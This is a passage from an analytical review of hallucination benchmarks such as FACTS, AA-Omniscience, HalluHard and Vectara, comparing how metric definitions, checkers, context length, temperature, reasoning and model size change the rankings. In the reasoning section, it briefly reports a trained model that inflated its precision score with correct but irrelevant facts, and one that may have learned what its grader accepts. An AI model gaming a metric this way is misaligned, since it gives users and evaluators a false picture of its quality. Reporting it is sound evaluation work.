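The subjects and the citation rule are more likely explanations, but no published result separates their effects. HalluHard also fails true statements that cite the wrong document, so the 92.8% doesn't mean that nine in ten of GPT-5's medical statements are false. The 1% also doesn't show that GPT-5's citations can be trusted. Adding HalluHard's citation instruction to the LongFact prompts and scoring the answers with HalluHard's checker could settle much of the question.

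### The four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard

HalluHard applies one citation rule to three of its four domains, while the FACTS Leaderboard of December 2025 combines four different tasks. FACTS Grounding, described earlier, measures whether a long answer stays within a supplied document. Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. Parametric has 2,104 short factual questions that the model must answer from memory. In Search, the model can use a search tool.

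Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on each part, so higher is better here. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Average | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 46.1 ± 3.6 | 76.4 ± 1.8 | 83.8 ± 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 46.9 ± 3.6 | 63.2 ± 2.0 | 63.9 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 44.1 ± 3.5 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 77.7 ± 1.6 |
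| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 39.9 ± 3.5 | 57.1 ± 2.1 | 74.8 ± 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 39.2 ± 3.5 | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 73.2 ± 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 41.0 ± 3.5 | 30.7 ± 2.0 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 41.5 ± 3.5 | 16.0 ± 1.5 | 67.9 ± 1.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first of the 15 tested models on Grounding but thirteenth on Search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second on Grounding but last on Search. Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranks first overall but scores five points lower than its predecessor on Grounding, a drop larger than the margins of error. Other differences are too small to matter, such as those on Grounding between Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which score within a point of one another.

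Across all 15 models, tau between two parts is never higher than 0.43 (Multimodal and Parametric). It is 0.09 between Grounding and Search and −0.09 between Multimodal and Search, so a model's rank on one of these parts barely predicts its rank on the other. The lowest tau between HalluHard's domains was 0.51. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because HalluHard includes some much weaker models that rank near the bottom in every domain, which raises the correlation. Still, it fits the earlier pattern that rankings change less between subjects than between tasks.

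### What the FACTS average hides

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 are less than a point apart on average, but they are not similar models. Opus is 26 points better at staying within a document, and o3 is 26 points better at recalling facts. A company that wants summaries of its own contracts has a clear choice between them, and the average conceals it.

The four parts also influence the overall ranking unequally. Each counts for a quarter of the average, but parts with more widely spread scores affect the ranking more. Parametric scores range from 15.8 to 76.4, while Search scores range only from 60.0 to 83.8. So the overall order of the 15 models agrees better with the Parametric order (tau of 0.77) than with the Grounding order (0.37). Someone who uses the overall ranking to pick a model for long, grounded answers is therefore relying mostly on how well models answer short questions from memory.

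Even within one part, accuracy can combine two abilities. An answer about an image counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts listed by human annotators and doesn't contradict their list, the image or common knowledge. These are the rates at which four models met each condition.

| Model | Covers the essential facts | Contains no contradiction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
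| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8% | 65.1% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on accuracy because it leaves less out. GPT-5 mini contradicts the evidence least often of the 15 models but ranks fifth. Grok 4 covers nearly as much as the two GPT models but contradicts the evidence in two thirds of its answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model's description of a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet covered all four essential facts. The answer still failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the signature was in black below the mural. Failing an answer for one wrong detail affects longer descriptions more because they contain more details that could be wrong.

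On HalluHard's three claim-level domains, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro without search score within about a point of each other, but on FACTS Parametric, Gemini leads by 46 points. Both tests draw on what the models remember, but FACTS counts a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, while HalluHard mostly ignores refusals. If Claude declines many questions that Gemini attempts, that would lower its FACTS score substantially but have little effect on its HalluHard score.

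### AA-Omniscience and wrong guesses

Another widely quoted test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does separate wrong answers from refusals. It has short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources, which also determine whether a model's answer is right. The test therefore measures factuality, and only in short answers. It matters here because readers are likely to compare its main figure, also called a hallucination rate, with HalluHard's.

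Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that runs the test, has a grading model mark each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, as in the third error rate calculated earlier for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini.

Accuracy and hallucination rate have ranked the models differently since the test came out in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported then that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. This supports the guess that Claude's low score on FACTS Parametric comes partly from declining to answer. The accuracy order is slightly different on FACTS Parametric, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks above Grok 4, followed by GPT-5.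 Both tests use short questions without tools, but FACTS Parametric takes its answers from Wikipedia and only includes questions that several open models got wrong.

The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, at three different effort settings (how much reasoning the model does before it answers). At maximum effort it answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves refusals neutral. If it is simply the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, these figures imply the following:

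- about 12% of all questions got a wrong answer (79 − 67)
- about 13% of its attempts were wrong, leaving partial answers aside (12 out of 91)
- about 57% of the questions it did not get right got a wrong answer (12 out of 21)

The last figure is the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it, though because of rounding it could be anywhere from the low 50s to the low 60s. At high effort, two settings away, an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64 give about the same rate. The model with the most knowledge in the test therefore has an alarming-sounding rate, mainly because the denominator contains few questions.

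Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%. Their low rates do mean fewer wrong answers, since whatever their accuracy, they can have answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B, presumably a very small model given its name, came third with 8%. If it answered only 5% of the questions correctly, it would have answered 7.6% wrongly, and 60% of its attempts would have been wrong. A model can therefore score well on this measure by refusing nearly every question, even if most of the answers it does give are wrong.

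### A possible reversal between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5

Second-hand figures that circulated in 2026 appear to show two benchmarks ranking the same pair of models in opposite orders. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reportedly had a lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience (28% against 48%) but a higher one on HalluHard without search (74.8% against 59.7%). Fan and colleagues' paper covers neither model, and Artificial Analysis has since replaced the AA-Omniscience question set, so its current scores can't be used to check the older ones.

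Even if all four numbers are right, they do not show that GLM-5.2 is the more reliable model on short questions. GLM-5.2 reportedly answered about 25% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. With a rate of 28% on the remaining 75%, it answered 21% of all questions wrongly, and about 46% of its attempts were wrong. Fable 5's accuracy is the missing figure, but it is possible to work out how high it would need to be:

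| To do better than GLM-5.2 on | Fable 5 would need an accuracy above |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 36% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 56% |

The first condition seems likely to hold, since Claude Opus 4.8 reportedly reached 47% on the same test. HalluHard's rate is also closer to a share of attempts, because it covers only claims the model chose to make. Measured that way, Claude's answers would probably be more reliable on both tests, and the choice of denominator would explain the reversal. The second condition is harder to judge. GLM-5.2 could still be the better choice for a user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

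The tests also measure different skills, which could reverse the order of the models, but these numbers are not good evidence that this happens. One skill is deciding whether to answer a single question, and the other is describing a cited document accurately over three turns.

### When the benchmark itself changes

Two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different versions of the test. The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and v1.1 has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected others. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models have a lower net score on the new version, although the models have not changed.

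Removing easy questions affects the measures differently. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, answers 1,200 wrongly and declines 1,200. If the operator drops 2,000 questions that the model got right, accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, and the share of all questions answered wrongly rises from 20% to 30%. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because its denominator excludes correct answers. This is one advantage of Artificial Analysis' definition, though the new and corrected questions can still change the rate.

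In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience. This change and changes to other tests together moved most models' scores on the company's overall index by less than a point. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its own scores could have moved more.

Within a single version of AA-Omniscience, scores depend very little on which questions are drawn from the same source. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of v1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991 (between scores, not ranks) and an average difference of 0.2 points. AA-Omniscience's disagreements with other benchmarks are therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky draw of its questions.

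Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which measures how often models introduce unsupported content when they summarize a document, has also changed versions. In August 2025 it still used about 1,000 short documents and checked the summaries with Vectara's own Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. Vectara later launched a new leaderboard with over 7,700 articles and a slightly different prompt. It described the new set as significantly more challenging and said the larger set should give a more accurate ranking.

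That may be true, but it means that a model's old and new rates measure different things. A rise in a model's rate may be due entirely to the harder articles, but the revised prompt could also affect how long or cautious its summaries are. Vectara had also planned to keep updating the checker, which could change the rates too. Scoring a few of the same models on both sets of articles, with one prompt and one version of the checker, would show how much of the change comes from the articles and whether the models' ranking stays the same.

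## Experiments that vary one factor at a time

The benchmarks compared so far differ in subject, rules, checker and answer length, so a gap between two of them rarely has one clear cause. Some researchers have changed a single factor and tried to hold the rest fixed. Few of these experiments isolate that factor completely, and several use short answers, but they give better clues about causes than comparisons between benchmarks do.

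### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues wrote a separate set of 350 short questions to test whether obscure subject matter explained HalluHard's high rates. Two of the set's five subjects, art and research papers, allow a controlled comparison. In each, half of the questions are about real but little-known items, such as a work shown at a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The other half are about items they invented. Both halves use the same templates, such as one that asks who wrote a paper with a given title.

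The models guessed more often about the real items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, while a little-known one has just enough to prompt a guess. If so, questions about obscure people could produce more hallucinations than questions about people who do not exist.

The pattern does not seem to extend to programming. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests, most of which asked for something impossible or non-existent. When a request named a plausible but non-existent JavaScript package, the models wrote code for it 94% of the time. One such package, "dotenv-vault-lite", misled 16 of the 17 models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for it. When a request misspelled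 the name of a real package, the models were misled only 14% of the time. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the contrast with HalluHard. Still, an invented package may look more familiar than an invented painting because package names follow regular patterns.

Fan and colleagues also saw little difference between the five subjects in their short test, whereas in HalluHard's long answers the hallucination rates were far lower on legal cases than on research questions. The results may differ because the short test made nearly every question extremely obscure, which removed one of the main ways subjects normally differ. If bar exam questions are easier mainly because the rules they cover are well known, that advantage should disappear when every question covers something hardly anyone has written about.

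Other possible reasons are that the short test has no legal, medical or coding questions, that its answers do not need citations, and that it is small. With 50 questions in a category, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a difference of 15 points between two subjects could easily go unnoticed. The result is consistent with obscurity mattering more than subject, but it cannot show that subject makes no difference.

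HalluHard's coding questions are another check because they cover one subject in four programming languages, of which Python is the most widely used. These are the shares of answers with at least one hallucination.

| Model | Python | R | Elixir | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 47.3% | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 39.3% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 30.0% | 29.3% | 35.0% | 34.0% |

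GPT-5 does more than twice as badly in Elixir and Scala as in Python, which fits the obscurity explanation, but the gap almost disappears for GPT-5.2-thinking. Obscurity therefore affects some models much more than others, and the ranking of two models could reverse when a test covers rare subjects instead of common ones.

### The same facts in short and long answers

A model might know a fact and still get it wrong in a long answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests this on 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. For each topic, a language model wrote five factual questions and one long question that asks for the same five facts. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions, and one judge model compared the answers with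 the reference facts. The topic, the facts and the judge stay the same, and only the format changes.

Almost all of the models were more accurate in the short format. For 73% to 78% of the facts, depending on the model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong. This figure, called alignment, sounds reassuring, but most of it comes from facts that the model got wrong twice. A made-up model with an accuracy of 40% in short answers, 35% in long answers and an alignment of 75% would have these results:

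| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the short answer | 25% | 15% |
| Wrong in the short answer | 10% | 50% |

This model gets 40% of the facts right when asked directly, but it gets more than a third of those wrong in the long answer. Alignment would be 53% even if correctness in the two formats were unrelated. A short-answer test is therefore informative about long answers, but it is far from a substitute for testing them.

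ul Islam and colleagues also report a signed score, which is the share of facts right in both formats minus the share wrong in both. It is negative for every model, and they treat this as a sign of systematic failure. But the signed score always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1 (0.40 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.25 in the example). It is negative whenever the average accuracy is below 50%, so it says nothing about consistency that the accuracies do not already say.

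Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Min and colleagues saw a similar decline towards the end of biographies. Position may well be the cause, but the facts also differ between positions. If the model that wrote the questions tended to start with the best-known fact about a topic, the fifth fact would be harder in any format. Shuffling the facts would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

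Errors also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next one was correct 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones, only 24%. ul Islam and colleagues take this as evidence that errors lead to more errors, but the evidence is weak because a mixture of easy and hard topics would produce much the same numbers. Suppose that a model gets each fact right 60% of the time on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and that no answer affects the next. Three errors in a row make it likely that the topic is obscure, so the next fact is right 24% of the time. Four correct facts make it almost certain that the topic is popular, so the next is right about 60% of the time.

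### Later turns in a conversation

The same problem affects HalluHard's trends over three turns, where rates rise in the tasks with citations and fall in coding. To support their view that models build on their own earlier mistakes, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. The count was 34 of 166 (20%) for GPT-5.2, 10 of 256 (about 4%) for Claude Opus 4.5, and 16 of 433 (about 4%) for DeepSeek-Reasoner. That seems too little copying to explain much of the rise for Opus or DeepSeek. An early mistake could still mislead a model without the same reference appearing again, but the count does not measure that.

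The questions also change from turn to turn. Each follow-up depends on the conversation so far, so different models get different third questions. In coding, the narrower follow-ups leave less room for invented packages. In the legal conversations, the model that plays the user is instructed to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles. Specific questions may be easier in coding and harder in law, where the answer needs a particular case and an accurate account of it. Narrower questions could then produce both trends, even if the length of the conversation had no effect.

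In a cleaner experiment, researchers would ask the model the same follow-up question twice, once at the end of the conversation and once at the start of a new one, with any missing background filled in. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that a rate measured on the first turn may not hold for the third, and that the direction of the change depends on the task.

### How a steady average can hide changing answers

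Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 35 right. The evaluator changes the wording slightly, and 15 of the right answers become wrong while 15 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 35%, although the verdict has changed on 30 questions. Some of the answers that were wrong both times may also have changed.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that this happens often. They tested 16 older open models on eight benchmarks and varied details that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options. Their measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes under at least one variation. These are the results for two models on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions.

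| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |

Llama-2 and Llama-3 score equally well on accuracy, but Llama-2 changes its answer about twice as often. It seems to be guessing on many questions, while more of Llama-3's errors are the same every time. This matters in practice because asking a question again can expose a guess but not a consistent mistake.

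The type of error also differs between datasets. When the prompt changed, most errors stayed the same on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but many more changed on Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that models have learned the misconceptions from the web but are guessing about medicine. That is plausible, but part of the difference could arise because they reordered the answer options on Med-HALT and the worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA.

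All eight benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the percentages do not apply to long answers. But a model's claim-level hallucination rate in long answers could likewise stay at 10% under two prompts while the claims that fail are largely different. When Ganesh and colleagues added a step that searched for documents before answering, errors became less common overall, but rewording a question often changed which document the search returned, and this made some answers less consistent.

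Averages may be less stable when rewording a request changes its apparent purpose. Dasu and colleagues put each programming request into one of ten settings. The models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as internal documentation, compared with 44% of those presented as a quick question and 43% of those from someone learning the language. The gap of about 21 points has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34. But each request appeared in only one setting, so the documentation requests may have been harder. Testing every request in all ten settings would separate the effect of the setting from the difficulty of the request.

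Dasu and colleagues calculate that the choice of request explains more of the variation in outcomes (34%) than the choice of model (15%). These shares depend on which requests and models they chose, but the models differed widely, with overall rates from 23% to 90%. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on 33 of the 270 requests, and no model failed on 10 others. Someone could therefore build an easy or a nearly impossible test from the same collection without changing the subject or the scoring.

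### Longer documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) varied the amount of text supplied with a question. The study, done at the AI company Kamiwaza, used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models. A program generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance and no language model had to judge the responses. Some questions were about things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which a model invents an answer.

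The table shows each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
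| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |

Only 11 models were tested at all three lengths, and all 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. The increase ranges from less than 1 point for Qwen3 4B to 62 points for GLM 4.6. The ranking also changes, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.29 between the shortest and longest settings, largely because GLM 4.6 drops from joint first to last. Without GLM 4.6, tau is 0.56.

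Roig reports that none of the tested models stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths, was not tested at this length. It might have done better, or its rate might have risen sharply as GLM 4.6's did. The longer prompts also contain more documents, and therefore more names and details to confuse, so the length of the text is not quite the only thing that changes.

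The trap questions are a narrow test, and most do not call for a long answer. Still, the result suggests that benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding, whose documents stop at 32,000 tokens, may not show how a model performs on longer documents. GLM 4.6 would look like one of the safer choices at 32,000 tokens, but it is the worst of the 11 models at 200,000.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token. Roig challenges the common advice to use zero for factual work, partly because a temperature above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware.

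This comparison suggests, if anything, a small advantage for temperature zero. Roig tested four settings, three of them above zero. If temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would be best about 75% of the time and zero about 25%. Zero was best in 47% of combinations.

In HalluHard, changing the temperature had little effect on either model's hallucination rate. GLM-4.7 averaged 77.1% at a temperature of 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at 0 and 59.6% at 1. Differences this small cannot explain much of the variation between datasets.

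At a temperature of zero, some models get stuck repeating themselves when the prompt is very long. With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14.1% of its answers at zero and 2.1% at a temperature of 1. Evaluators would then get different scores from the same run depending on whether they drop unfinished answers or count them as failures.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with their non-reasoning counterparts. The comparison used VeriScore and six sets of long-form prompts, including two (Factory-Hard and FactBench-Hard) whose creators had selected the prompts for difficulty. The table gives precision, the share of claims that search results supported.

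| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen-2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75.0% | 65.3% | 73.6% | 56.7% |
| FAVA | 63.0% | 50.8% | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 66.9% | 55.5% | 65.7% | 53.1% |
| Biographies | 39.8% | 31.8% | 26.5% | 15.5% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.3% | 14.8% | 22.6% | 13.9% |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.9% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 46.1% |

The reasoning model does worse in all 12 comparisons, by 7.5 to 16.9 points. This effect holds across datasets, even though the same model's precision can be three or four times higher on one dataset than on another.

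Reasoning appears to hurt in the previous study, but in HalluHard it appears to help or make little difference. GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate fell from 58.8% to 53.8% with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's newer V3.2 models scored about the same with reasoning (76.8%) and without (75.8%).

The number of claims could explain part of this. QwQ had more supported claims per answer than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), so it gave users more correct information along with many more errors. But R1 had fewer supported claims than V3 (27.0 against 30.7), so more correct detail cannot explain its lower precision. Longer answers also raise the claim-level hallucination rate only if the extra claims are less reliable than the rest. In HalluHard's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on legal cases, Opus produced 23% more claims for the checker at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but its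 hallucination rate was slightly lower (44.8% against 46.2%).

Differences between model families look more important. On the same legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of the improvement came from turning reasoning on, and the rate did not fall consistently as effort increased. Chen and colleagues suspect that models such as R1 hallucinate more because developers trained their reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, which does not reward factual accuracy in tasks such as writing biographies.

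To test whether different training would help, they taught Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering and rewarded it for supported claims and for answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's. Its precision improved on all six datasets, from an average of 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. Reasoning therefore does not have to make a model less factual. The experiment does not show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the same factuality training without reasoning might have worked too. The model may also have partly learned what VeriScore accepts, since VeriScore both supplied part of the reward and measured the result, although in two different implementations.

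A model can raise its precision, and so lower its hallucination rate, by listing correct but irrelevant facts. In an early version of the training, when the model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Its precision was high, but it had barely answered the question. In a later test, rewarding only precision and the number of supported claims raised precision to 74.5%, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37% of the time.

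The dataset and the scoring rules also matter. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's rate fell by 13 points on legal cases and 4 on research questions but rose slightly on medical guidelines, from 72.7% to 74.0%. In a third test that included DeepSeek, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for descriptions of about 200 words that include three specified facts about a person, place or other subject. Among answers that described the right subject, R1 did no worse than V3, getting 33.5% of the facts wrong compared with V3's 35.9%.

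VeriScore checks everything in a model's answer, while KGHaluBench checks only the three requested facts. R1's extra errors may therefore be mostly in details that weren't requested, but this is a guess. The studies may also have used different versions of the DeepSeek models. The way a developer trains a model to reason seems to explain most of the disagreement, while the dataset and the choice of claims affect the size of the measured difference.

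### Model size

Larger models usually hallucinate less, but the benefit depends on the kind of question. The 17 models Dasu and colleagues tested range from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The table below shows their hallucination rates on two main groups of requests, and the last column covers a subset of the second group.

| Model size (parameters) | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but non-existent | Non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages |
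|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

An example from the first group is a request to count the distinct items in a stream exactly, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. A model can work out from general principles that this is impossible, but it can't use them to determine whether somebody has published a package with a particular name.

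The Spearman correlation between model size and hallucination rate is −0.71 for impossible requests and −0.47 for plausible inventions. The second correlation is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.059). With only 17 models, the gap between the two correlations is not very strong evidence by itself, but the rates in the table also fall more for impossible requests (52 points) than for plausible inventions (27 points).

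These models differ in more than size. Dasu and colleagues ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, and two of the four smallest models date from 2023. The fairest comparison is between two models from one family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B. The larger one has about six times as many parameters, but both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on impossible requests (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

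Robertson and colleagues found a similar split between identifying a subject and getting its details right. Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing altogether in 55% of attempted answers, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. The share of wrong facts in the remaining answers fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Facts are checked only in answers that identify the right subject, so small models are checked on subjects that are presumably better known, while large models are also checked on obscure ones. On the same set of subjects, the larger models' advantage in details would probably be greater.

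HalluHard compares three sizes of GPT-5. From the smallest to the largest, the hallucination rate fell by 24.5 percentage points on legal cases but only 2.5 on medical guidelines, where even the largest model's rate was 92.8%. A researcher who tested only medical guidelines might conclude that model size has little effect on hallucination.

In Roig's tests, the benefit also depends on whether the document contains an answer. The table compares three sizes of Llama 3.1 at 32,000 tokens with GLM 4.5 Air. Each result is from the temperature at which the model did best on that measure, except the 8B model's result for correct answers, which is from its best overall setting.

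| Model | Correct answers to questions about one document | Invented answers to trap questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 27% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91% | 3% |

The 70B model is much better than the 8B model at finding facts but invents answers more often. GLM 4.5 Air finds about as many facts as the 70B model and hardly ever invents an answer. Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training, which would explain why model family predicts it better than size does.

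## Automatic checkers tested against human labels

Ding and colleagues' results suggest that a checker alone can create a difference between datasets. Researchers run checkers on human-labelled claims to find out how often this happens.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers this way. Two were general models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three were smaller models trained to decide whether a document supports a claim (Bespoke-7B, MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa). They used 11 labelled datasets, or 14 after splitting RAGTruth into its four parts. Most of the claims are single sentences from longer summaries or answers.

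### One model on four parts of RAGTruth

The table shows the share of Llama-2-70B-chat's claims that annotators and checkers considered unsupported on each part of RAGTruth.

| Judge | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Recent news summaries | Web questions | Yelp business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.8% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.1% | 5.9% | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.5% | 13.4% | 28.1% | 46.2% |
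| Bespoke-7B | 10.9% | 7.9% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 16.6% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 67.7% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 26.3% | 21.8% | 32.3% | 58.1% |

Llama's rate on the web questions was its lowest according to the annotators but its second-highest according to all five checkers. The business descriptions have the highest rate in both the human labels and the checkers' results, but most checkers exaggerate the gap between the lowest and highest rates, which is 16 percentage points in the human labels and 43 in Bespoke-7B's results.

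Checkers can also report rates that are too low. On a dataset called Reveal, annotators found 76% of GPT-3's claims unsupported, while GPT-4-turbo, used as a checker, found 63% unsupported. On summaries of dialogue from TofuEval-MediaSum, annotators found rates between 18% and 21% for all six systems. GPT-4-turbo's rates were between 6% and 13%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's were between 29% and 36%. A familiar checker therefore won't necessarily err in its usual direction on a new dataset.

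The human labels are open to question too. In the version of RAGTruth used here, they mark hallucinations in 11% of Llama-2-7B's answers to web questions, but the figure given earlier was 51%. The two versions may cover different answers or count different kinds of unsupported text. GPT-4-turbo flagged 37% of these answers, which is far too many if the correct rate is 11% and too few if it is 51%. But the disagreement between checkers does not depend on the labels. On the same CNN/Daily Mail summaries, one checker flagged 7% of Llama-2-70B's claims and another flagged 26%.

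### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A checker can make two kinds of error, so its performance on a dataset takes two numbers to describe:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that it accepts.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B both have an average balanced accuracy of about 77%, but they often flag different claims. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims flagged by at least one of the two checkers, the share flagged by both was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9.

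Suppose two checkers each flag 100 of the same 1,000 claims, and 65 claims are on both lists. Both checkers give a hallucination rate of 10%, but the lists share only 65 of their 135 distinct claims, or 48%. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong could draw different conclusions from the two lists.

The balance between the two kinds of error also changes with the dataset.

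| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo TPR | GPT-4-turbo TNR | Bespoke-7B TPR | Bespoke-7B TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 68% | 53% | 53% | 67% |
| LFQA | 93% | 73% | 92% | 79% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 96% | 41% | 92% | 53% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74% | 86% | 65% | 91% |

On ExpertQA, the two checkers have almost the same balanced accuracy (about 60%) but nearly opposite strengths. A single agreement figure, such as the 82% that Stolfo reports for TRUE, cannot show this difference.

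### The same true rate on two datasets

ExpertQA and LFQA both consist of long answers to questions. Suppose that 20% of a model's claims are unsupported on each dataset. This is realistic for ExpertQA, where the human-labeled rates for six systems range from 12% to 34%.

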